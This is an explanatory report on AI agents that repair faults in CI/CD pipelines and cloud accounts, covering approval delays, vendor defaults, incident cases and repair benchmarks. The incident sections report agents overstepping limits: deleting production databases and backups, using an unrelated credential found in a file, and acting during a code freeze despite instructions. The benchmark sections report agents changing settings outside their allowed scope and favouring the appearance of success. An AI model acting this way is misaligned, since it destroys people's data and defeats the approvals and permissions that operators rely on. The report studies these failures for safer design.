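# Risks of autonomous remediation by AI agents in CI/CD pipelines and cloud environments

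## What is autonomous remediation, and how does a repair reach a live system?

Autonomous remediation means that an AI agent finds a fault in a running computer system, or in the pipeline that builds and releases its software, and applies the repair without a person carrying out each step. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a command line. Engineers have automated repairs with scripts for decades, such as deleting old logs when a disk fills up or restarting a server that stops answering. A script runs the same action every time. An agent reads the logs and settings before choosing an action, so the same symptom may lead to a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, as Microsoft says of its own product. Engineers can read a script before it runs, but they cannot see which action an agent will choose until it has chosen.

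### Pipelines, cloud APIs and controllers

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment) pipeline automatically processes each change to a piece of software. When a developer submits a change, the pipeline builds the program, runs the tests and, if they pass, puts the new version into service. Configuration files, usually kept beside the code, define these steps. Some of them also set the requirements for a release, such as which tests it must pass and who must approve it, so anyone who can edit those files can in effect release anything.

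The software then runs on machines, disks and networks that a company rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. Customers control these through the provider's API, a set of web addresses that accept requests from programs. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares the API to the system calls of an operating system. The web console, command line and programming library all send it the same few kinds of request, to read, create, update or destroy a resource. The provider carries out requests from anyone who presents valid credentials, including a one-line request to delete a resource.

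Teams with larger systems seldom send these requests by hand. They use infrastructure as code, which means they declare in files which cloud resources should exist, and a tool such as Terraform, the market leader, works out the requests. The "plan" step compares the files with what exists and lists the resources to create, change or destroy, and the "apply" step makes those changes. Careful review of the plan matters because a small edit can have a large effect. In one task Yang and colleagues set their agents, an Azure virtual machine had to move from the "standard" type to the cheaper "spot" type. This changes one attribute in the file, but Terraform has to destroy the machine and build another.

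A reconciling controller compares and corrects continuously, without pausing for anyone to read a plan. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, works this way. If the declaration asks for three copies of a web server and one crashes, a controller starts another. If a human or an agent kills a misbehaving copy, the controller starts an identical one from the same declaration, with the same fault, so a lasting repair has to change the declaration. Some teams keep the declaration in their code repository and let a controller copy it into the live system, where a direct fix may last only until the next comparison.

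### The remediation loop

In a hypothetical example, a company's test jobs, which each create a temporary storage volume (a virtual disk), start to fail. The repair takes six steps.

1. Detect: a monitoring alarm reports the failures and starts the agent.
2. Diagnose: the agent reads the job logs, finds that the company's cloud account has reached its limit on storage volumes, and requests a list of the existing ones.
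3. Propose: the list shows a volume named V-17 as unused, so the agent proposes to delete it.
4. Approve: at 10:00 the engineer on duty reads the proposal and approves it.
5. Apply: at 10:20, after working through other items in its queue, the agent sends the delete command.
6. Verify: the agent reruns a failed job, the job passes, and the agent closes the incident.

A repair can be delayed at nearly every step. Diagnosis takes minutes because the model reads the result of each query before choosing the next. Approval takes as long as a person takes to notice a message. AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a page of the programming reference for its operations agent, describes how one product handles this wait. The service pauses the tool call that needs approval and uses an identifier to match the later decision to that call. When the call resumes, it relies on what the agent read before the pause, unless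 something checks again. In the V-17 case, the delay comes after the approval, where it is easier to overlook because everyone involved believes the matter is settled.

The check-to-use gap is the time between checking a fact and acting on it. By 10:00, checks had confirmed that nobody was using volume V-17 and that the engineer had agreed to its deletion. The agent relied on both facts at 10:20. Security engineers call failures in this gap time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) errors, and they long predate AI. In the textbook case, a program confirms that a user may write to a file, but an attacker swaps in a different file before the program opens it. That gap lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but with an agent it stretches to minutes or hours because each step waits for a model and often for a person too.

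The last step, verification, does little to help because in the example it tests whether the jobs run again, and they would run again even if V-17 had held somebody's database.

### Proposing a change and applying it

Many agents stop after the third step. They open a pull request, a proposed change to a repository that other people can read, test and discuss before a maintainer merges it. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay et al., 2026) describes a working example in dotnet/runtime, the repository for the core of Microsoft's .NET platform. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates pipeline failures and files reports on them. A second agent reads the reports, attempts repairs and opens draft pull requests, or asks the code's owners for help when it cannot work out a fix. A third agent runs daily, assesses the other two agents' work and the maintainers' feedback,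 and proposes edits to the agents' written instructions, also as a draft pull request. AWS has published a similar design for cloud upgrades, in which a failed deployment automatically triggers a diagnosis and then a pull request with a code fix.

A bad patch in a pull request does no harm until someone merges it. An agent that applies its own repair calls the cloud API directly, so a customer may be the first to notice a mistake.

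*From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) explains the safety of present systems by a related distinction between data-plane and control-plane authority. Data-plane authority covers local work within a pipeline run, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority is the power to change the pipeline's configuration, deployment policies or approval gates. None of the research prototypes and commercial platforms examined let an agent use control-plane authority without human approval. None had formal verification of the agent's behaviour, or safety constraints that worked independently of the surrounding infrastructure. Releases therefore depend on that infrastructure for protection, through pull request review, repository permissions and policy gates. If so, the agent must not be able to alter it, because a loosened review rule affects every later release,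 whereas a bad patch spoils one change and review may catch it.

Barnes and colleagues expect the line to erode gradually. A team might first let an agent write patches, then edit workflow definitions, and later adjust deployment thresholds. Each extension looks reasonable when the team makes it, but control of releases passes to the agent without anyone deciding that it should. The third agent in dotnet/runtime already works close to the line because its edits affect how the other agents behave. Human review of those edits keeps the arrangement within the pattern.

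The argument is persuasive for agents that work through repositories, though it draws partly on vendors' public documentation, which its authors concede may be incomplete or coloured by marketing. A larger problem is that it covers less of the field than it did when it appeared in May 2026, because vendors now sell agents that write directly to the cloud. Deleting V-17 is a direct write of this kind, rather than a patch or a change to the pipeline's rules. It involves no pull request, so keeping an agent out of the pipeline's controls does not protect the volume.

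### How widely teams use such agents

The best figures on adoption come from open-source software. For *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) took almost 197,000 active GitHub repositories in October 2026, each with at least 300 commits, and searched their pipeline files for calls to coding agents. They found such calls in the histories of 6,345 repositories, about 3%. The share was 7.9% among projects less than a year old and 2.6% among older ones. They estimate that 44% of adopting repositories drop their agent workflows within a year.

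Few of these agents repair anything. Ogenrwot and colleagues classed 38.4% of the 9,265 agent workflows present at the latest count as reviewing code, 34.4% as triage (sorting incoming reports and requests) and only 5.7%, or roughly 530, as implementing changes. Those labels are inferred, and the dataset records what the files declare, which may not match what ran. It also excludes private company repositories and misses agents that a workflow calls through an unrecognised wrapper or a file stored elsewhere.

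GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that turns plain-language instructions into pipeline jobs, is a fast-growing route into the pipeline. Its share of newly detected agent workflows rose from 0.4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 26.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Khelifi and colleagues searched GitHub for this system alone and found 4,533 workflow files in 1,528 repositories. Only 365 of those repositories had ten or more stars, a rough sign of interest from people other than the owner.

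The main evidence on agents that operate cloud systems is their makers' documentation, which describes what the products may do but not how many customers let them do it. The two largest vendors have chosen different defaults.

AWS sells an agent that investigates incidents, called AWS Ops Agent (formerly AWS DevOps Agent). According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent gained "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks it to perform, on 25 August 2026. Read-only actions are on by default, but actions that create or modify resources are off. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) turned on the create and modify actions that same week, which took two steps, and tested the agent on a demonstration network with a deliberate fault. The agent diagnosed a missing network route and asked for approval. Takayama approved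 the repair, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. The agent could not make a second repair, restoring a deleted firewall rule, because AWS had not put that operation on its list of supported actions.

According to the AWS guide that Takayama quotes, AWS's agent needs separate approval for every write and refuses to delete resources even when an operator approves, because operators should delete them using their own credentials. It would therefore have left V-17 alone. The product has since changed, and AWS's *Document history* lists new pages on 2 December 2026 about repair plans that the agent runs one stage at a time, with ways to stop a plan and roll back its changes.

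Microsoft's counterpart is Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running). With the right permissions, it can run any action that the Azure command line offers, including deletions. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts and then reports what it did. New agents start in Review, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous, and the agent-wide setting applies only where a plan or task has none of its own. So if a customer creates an agent in Review and then adds an incident plan without changing its autonomy option, the agent will make repairs under that plan without asking for approval. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents on the same page, so it is unclear why incident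 plans default to Autonomous.

Permissions are a separate check. An agent in Autonomous mode that lacks permission for a write must ask a user for temporary access, according to a companion version of Microsoft's page. Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent sends emails and chat messages without approval unless the customer adds further controls.

Smaller vendors advertise more. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports a December interview that Venkat Ramakrishnan, president of the start-up NeuBird AI, gave to the video outlet theCUBE. Ramakrishnan said the company's agent can pick up a newly published vulnerability, build a patch through the customer's pipeline and help roll it out under the customer's "approvals and gates in a matter of milliseconds to seconds". This is a sales claim, made at a trade event to one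 of the event's paid media partners. If the claim is accurate, the approvals would have to be rules the customer wrote in advance, because nobody can read a patch in milliseconds.

### Four ways to lose V-17

An agent with access like Azure's, or one a company built for itself, could delete V-17 at 10:20. The deletion can go wrong in four ways.

- Too much access: the agent's credentials cover every volume in the account, so a slip in the identifier destroys V-71 instead.
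- An approval that no longer matches what runs: the engineer has second thoughts and withdraws the approval at 10:10, but the command still goes through on the strength of the click at 10:00.
- A target that changes before the write: at 10:12 a colleague starts keeping a database on V-17, and eight minutes later the agent deletes it.
- An agent that has lost its turn: the agent stalls, a second agent takes over the job and decides to keep V-17, and at 10:20 the first one resumes and sends its old command.

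## What damage have agents done to live systems?

Since mid-2025, agents have deleted the live databases of several small businesses and projects and, by one disputed account, interrupted a service inside AWS for 13 hours. In each case the agent was doing an ordinary job for its user, with no attacker involved. The agents usually had credentials that allowed more access than the job required.

An early case involved Replit, whose agent builds and runs software from users' descriptions. In July 2025, the agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, despite repeated instructions not to make changes (Kumar, HN et al., 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*). *SNARE* (2026), a paper on overeager coding agents, cites an AI Incident Database entry that puts the loss at 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

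### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, failed in one region (a geographic group of data centres). Two months later, the Financial Times and Amazon published conflicting explanations.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's version, which is based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. Employees also described a second outage involving Amazon's Q Developer tool, and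 a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said that only Cost Explorer failed, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. AWS had told Reuters that the region was one of its two in mainland China. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

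Amazon called the claim that the second outage had affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier made a narrower statement to the Financial Times, that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the tool caused trouble in some internal system, but that is a guess.

Both sides agree that an engineer using an AI tool had wider permissions than AWS intended, and that AWS afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to production (the systems that customers use). Amazon acknowledged that an AI tool was involved but called this "a coincidence". In its rebuttal, Amazon described the interruption as brief but did not give its length or address the report that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

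The remaining dispute is largely over whether to call the excess permissions or the decision to delete the environment the cause. Kiro could not have deleted the environment without those permissions, but they would have done no harm that day if no person or machine had decided to delete it. Amazon's comparison with other developer tools holds for the permissions but is weaker for the decision, because a conventional tool does not choose deletion as a way to fix something, although an engineer might have. Amazon has not published its internal postmortem, which could show what Kiro proposed and whether the engineer approved it.

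Amazon responded similarly to a later Financial Times story about outages on its retail website. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool did not need write access to contribute to the outage, because the engineer acted on its advice.

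### DataTalks.Club, early 2026

Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform and runs DataTalks.Club, a community of more than 100,000 people learning data skills. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a new laptop to set up a second website. To save money, he planned for the new site to share a private network and gateway server with the existing course platform. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against sharing and Grigorev overruled it.

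A small set-up mistake on the laptop then left the automation unable to distinguish real resources from those that were safe to delete, according to Fortune (2026). A clean-up meant to remove duplicates erased the production system. In *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), Grigorev admits having left the agent to both review Terraform's plan and apply it. Two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards disappeared along with the automated snapshots, Grigorev wrote in a post reproduced in DeepakNess' *Claude Code wiped entire production database*. AWS support recovered the data within about a day.

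Grigorev rightly took much of the blame. The agent's early advice was sound, and although he knew Terraform well, he had removed the check that would probably have caught the mistake.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, posted the fullest account of how an AI agent deleted the company's production data, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on Saturday 25 April. Crane dates the deletion to the previous afternoon. Some reports date it to the 25th, including Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which mistakenly calls that day a Friday.

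The agent was part of Cursor, a popular AI code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Without being asked, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's software. It looked for an API token (a string of characters that works like a password) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also authorised deletions.

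The agent sent a single request to delete the volume that held the production database, and Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, as Railway had warned in its documentation.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the renters who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

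The missing data came back on Sunday evening. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Cooper both say Railway restored it within 30 minutes of the two making contact. Most of the outage was therefore spent waiting for someone at Railway who could help. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message announcing the recovery, dated 27 April, and says the data was apparently restored in full.

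Railway staff member Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups. The deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable on the dashboard. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used. If the offsite copy existed throughout, Crane's account matched what a customer could see but was wrong about what Railway held.

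Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively gives full access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also had tokens limited to a workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the widest access. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since extended the delay to the older API route that the agent used.

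When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, and much of the press coverage treated this as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The list is therefore poor evidence of what led to the deletion. An engineer could test one of its claims, that the agent assumed a deletion in staging would affect only staging and never checked whether the volume was shared. A full log of the agent's commands would settle that, but Crane published only the final one. In the days after the incident, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had given a public account, so the available accounts came from the customer and the hosting company, each of which had reason to blame the other.

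### Cases after PocketOS

In each of two complaints on Railway's support forum, a user brought a fault to Railway's own agent, which reportedly deleted storage to fix it. These cases are closer to autonomous remediation than any described above. According to Abdelwahab, the agent holds destructive changes for the user to review.

In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), the user had asked why a database had crashed. The agent suggested that the volume might be corrupted and, according to the user, erased it and made a new one. Railway disputed this in an automated reply, which noted that the user's own screenshots showed both operations as "Discarded" and concluded that neither had taken effect. In the other complaint, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo had asked for an analysis of a connection error and reports that the agent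 replaced the database and a disk holding about 400 MB of production backups with empty ones. Nobody replied in the thread, and the user later marked it solved. Outsiders cannot tell whether either user lost anything.

A better-described case followed in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post. While reworking part of a website, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database and let it run commands and fix problems in the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure, to compare two versions of that structure. For such a comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that it wipes and rebuilds from saved instructions. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow.

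Prisma wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then began rebuilding them from outdated instructions that had never included two of the tables, so those two were missing from the rebuilt version. A few minutes later the agent stopped, checked for damage and told the developer what it had done. This was a personal project, and the developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

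The command in this case was a comparison, and it was destructive because one address was wrong. A filter that blocks commands containing words like "delete" or "drop" would have let it through. The account is first-hand but comes from one person, and Antipov reports no outside confirmation.

Later reports are less well documented. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* gave a second-hand account of an agent deleting a finished television season from a production company's server.

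Nearly all of these cases resemble the first way of losing V-17 in the earlier example, in which the agent has too much access and gets the target wrong. None of the published accounts describes an approval that was withdrawn or a target that changed before the write, or an agent that had lost its turn. Those failures may be rarer, but they are also harder to spot. Someone would have to compare timestamps from two systems to discover that a colleague started using V-17 eight minutes before its deletion, and a founder writing about a disaster the next day is unlikely to have done that.

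### The outages of November 2026

Over about a week in mid-November 2026, many Americans could not use their bank accounts, board flights or read email. US aviation authorities ordered the longest nationwide ground stop since 9/11. Microsoft's Outlook failed, and JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the failures.

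The evidence for AI's part in this damage mostly concerns patches, the updates that close security flaws. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) explains that AI models now find flaws faster than staff can safely fix them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the bank outages and to the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA). The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same.

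*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collects the organisations' public explanations, which were more mundane. Chase blamed an internal software bug. The aviation authorities blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment, and Microsoft blamed a months-old bug combined with heavy traffic and reduced capacity. Chase's explanation is compatible with the one from Warner's office, since a hurried patch can introduce a bug. The other two fit it less well. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that these were cascading failures of a kind engineers have known for decades, with "nothing to do with shipping code with AI".

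It is also unclear how unusual the week was. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But it counted three major outages over the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five.

Neither Forlini nor Walker reports an agent applying any of the patches. In Forlini's account, AI finds the flaws and may recommend fixes, which overworked people approve and install. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". On this evidence, the November outages resemble the Amazon incident, in which an engineer followed bad advice from a wiki, rather than the PocketOS incident.

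### What collections of incidents can show

Several groups have tried to count such cases, and their totals range from nine to several hundred. The security company Adversa AI lists nine publicly documented cases over fourteen months in which a coding agent destroyed data. It estimates that the user had turned off the safety settings in about half of them. In another case, the agent acknowledged an instruction not to run anything and then ran more commands. Adversa AI finds that the agents were usually attempting a routine, correct action, such as clearing a cache, and that the damage came from small errors in the commands, such as misplaced quotation marks.

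*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker. The cases come from 7,246 public records dated September 2023 to May 2026. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security vendor Cyera, used Claude to filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand.

The figure of 188 should be treated with caution. Halamish and Tokarev's published categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total. Only 65 of those cases involve deleted data or code. Others include trading losses, runaway bills and driverless taxis that stopped in traffic. Some examples are GitHub complaints that nobody appears to have checked. Halamish and Tokarev also describe two AWS outages involving AI tools without mentioning Amazon's denial.

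PocketOS offers a simple test of how well such collections keep up with the facts, because its data came back within days.

- The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry gives the right date, uses the word "reportedly" and mentions that Railway helped to recover the data. One of the three press reports filed under it, the Cybersecurity News article with the impossible Friday, predates the recovery.
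- OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an international incident monitor, records "significant data loss".
- Halamish and Tokarev wrote a month after the recovery that some recent data was permanently lost, which contradicts both Railway and Crane.

Early press accounts, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, ended with PocketOS relying on a three-month-old backup, and that version still circulates despite having been corrected.

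The registry by Kumar and colleagues is the most careful of the collections. They gathered 602 candidates, merged duplicates to reach 487 records, and required a source and a supporting quotation for each. They point out that a quotation proves only that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true. In 92 records, something went wrong without any adversary, and 87 of those incidents caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues, too, disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

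These counts can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody knows how many times agents have worked on live systems without incident. This also makes trends hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Wider use would produce such a rise even if agents failed at a constant rate, and so would greater press interest. Under-reporting lowers the counts, since companies have little reason to publish a mistake they quietly fixed.

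In Kumar and colleagues' records of generative AI agents taking action, real harm occurred in 54% of cases with a fully autonomous agent and in 8% of cases where a person had to approve the action. This difference is weak evidence that human approval prevents harm, because 23 of the 25 records in the approval group are research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed security flaws, which almost never involve harm to anyone. The difference mostly reflects how the cases became public, and people seldom publish cases in which an approval step worked.

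*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines 547 confirmed failures from GitHub's issue trackers. Consistent with the cases above, it finds that the most consequential failures arose in ordinary tasks, not from malicious use. Contributing factors include agents misjudging their surroundings and favouring the appearance of success over correct work. Safety tests can miss such failures entirely. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a well-known test suite for agents, and found that an attacker's instruction triggers every one of its 1,054 cases.

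### The ordinary causes of large outages

Agents caused little of the large-scale cloud disruption in 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. In March, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In October, an underground cable fault cut power to a Google data centre in London and disrupted services for about six hours. A Microsoft outage in November lasted more than 24 hours. The AWS outage of October 2025, which took down Reddit and Snapchat, did not involve AI either.

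One outage on the list closely resembles an agent's mistake, though Haranas reports no AI in the incident. In February, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, ran an automatic job to remove blocks of internet addresses that were no longer in use. The job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100 of them, roughly a quarter of the addresses that customers had brought to the service, before engineers stopped it, and the disruption lasted six hours. The incident supports part of Amazon's argument about Kiro, since it shows that conventional automation with broad permissions can also delete live resources as if they were unused.

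Rankings of the biggest outages count how many people lost service, so PocketOS would not appear in them. Its customers were small rental firms, and for a weekend they lost three months of bookings. A power cut at a data centre interrupts far more businesses but usually leaves their data intact, whereas an agent that deletes the only copy of a database can permanently harm a small company.

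## How often do agents repair the fault, and how often do they act wrongly?

In an October 2026 test on live systems, ten AI models made acceptable repairs in 26% to 59% of attempts, and the best model reached 64% at its best setting. Researchers can't get such rates from incident reports, so they use benchmarks. They set up a copy of a cloud application, send it simulated customer traffic, break something on purpose (fault injection) and give an agent the tools to fix it. They know what they broke, so they can check the agent's work and give the same fault to other agents.

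### Repair rates on live test systems

Two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, established this method on Kubernetes. Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab shows agents built on GPT-4 repairing between 27% and 67% of faults. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reuses 34 problems from these two benchmarks and adds harder ones, for a total of 90. The faults range from a wrong network port to a failing disk. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model grades against a checklist. It then tries to repair the system, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy.

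Clark and colleagues tested three agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, running each agent-model pairing three times per problem. Depending on the pairing and the conditions, the agents diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of faults correctly and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%. No pairing both correctly diagnosed and repaired the fault in more than 60.7% of runs.

The agents did much worse on 13 new problems of kinds missing from the earlier benchmarks. Claude Code got both parts right 60.8% of the time on the borrowed problems but 28.2% on the new ones, and OpenAI's Codex fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. In one new problem, a disk intermittently failed to return data. The agents blamed the application's own code, and in the runs that Clark and colleagues describe, none proposed checking the disk. Harmless background disturbances, such as an unrelated program restarting, also lowered every pairing's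 diagnosis rate. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible oddity they saw, even after finding evidence of the real fault.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 20 tasks in three applications: an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service. The models made 3,000 attempts, each limited to an hour. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59% of attempts averaged over all its settings, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 44%. Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 came last with 26%. Longer reasoning made little difference. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost of an attempt more than doubled.

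Newer models have superseded all of those tested in SREGym. Since the *Incident-Arena* tests, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, and none of the benchmarks described here includes either model. The lower result in *Incident-Arena* (64%, compared with 78.5% in SREGym) does not show that agents got worse, because *Incident-Arena* defines success more strictly and uses different tasks, designed to expose weaknesses in leading models.

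### What a repair rate hides

Some benchmarks check little more than whether the symptom has gone, so they would count the deletion of V-17 as a successful repair. ITBench counts a fault as repaired when its alarm clears, and Clark and colleagues note that a crude loop that keeps restarting programs can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect. SREGym checks for the defect itself, but according to a comparison of 13 benchmarks by Fu and colleagues, it does not check whether the agent damaged anything else. A repair rate also does not distinguish an agent that gave up from one that broke a second service, because both score zero.

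*Incident-Arena* therefore requires each attempt to pass two tests. The first measures whether customers' requests succeed, and how quickly, for three minutes after the agent finishes. The second restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent left protected data alone and changed only the settings the task allowed.

In 448 attempts, about 15% of the total, the agent changed a setting outside that list, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. In 782 attempts, the repair appeared to work when the agent finished but did not last through a restart or the next trigger. These groups overlap. The paper's totals are also slightly inconsistent, since it classifies 1,948 failures but its pass rates imply about 1,860.

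Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but 41% of those attempts still failed. About half of these failures came from stopping too soon, for example while a backlog of work was still draining or before clearing up duplicate records that the fault had created. Nearly all the others failed the safety test. In 38 attempts, the agent fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum. Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that did. Part of that gap may exist because agents have more reason to keep making changes when the service has not recovered.

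On DBA-Bench, a benchmark of faults in a widely used database, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method (cited by Fu and colleagues).

### Wrong diagnosis, wrong remedy and needless repair

An agent can misidentify the fault, identify it correctly but choose a remedy that fails, or repair something that was not broken. These errors call for different safeguards, but a single score combines them.

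When agents in SREGym misdiagnosed a fault, they still repaired it in 22% to 62% of runs. Sometimes a familiar symptom led them to a remedy that happened to work, and sometimes they saw that the fault persisted and tried something else. Without background disturbances, the Stratus agent, running Sonnet 4.6, averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Extra attempts do no harm on a test system, but in production each one changes a live system based on a wrong diagnosis. The benchmark still records a success if the last attempt works.

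An agent can also misdiagnose a fault by blaming healthy components along with the true cause, and if it repaired everything it blamed, it would alter those healthy components too. ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench that tests diagnosis but not repair, deducts points when a model names extra components. When the benchmark launched in May 2026, its Hugging Face page listed a top score of 47%, by Claude Opus 4.7.

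*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on wrong remedies. The researchers injected faults into a demonstration online shop, recorded 302 incidents and asked models for a diagnosis and a repair plan. They compared each plan with lists of valid and invalid repairs for that incident. The best-performing models, which retrieved reference material before answering, named the faulty service in 91% to 99.7% of cases. Even when they identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, 39.5% to 62.0% of their plans were invalid. A typical error was to restart a service that could not look up another service's address, which does not fix the lookup. A fixed table of one remedy per fault type, given the correct diagnosis every time, gave a valid repair in 59.9% of cases, about as often as the best model.

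SREGym agents failed to repair the fault in 11% to 32% of the runs they diagnosed correctly, a lower rate than Qi and colleagues found. One likely reason is that SREGym agents can watch the system and try again, whereas Qi and colleagues scored a single plan. Qi and colleagues also replayed a plan on the live shop only if it had already passed the comparison, so some plans marked invalid might have worked. They tested models from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

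An agent can also choose the right remedy but apply it to the wrong target, such as deleting V-71 instead of V-17. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an expired build file or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, from fully explicit to vague, and turned off all confirmation prompts. In 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Among only the runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%, which the paper's abstract wrongly attributes to all runs.

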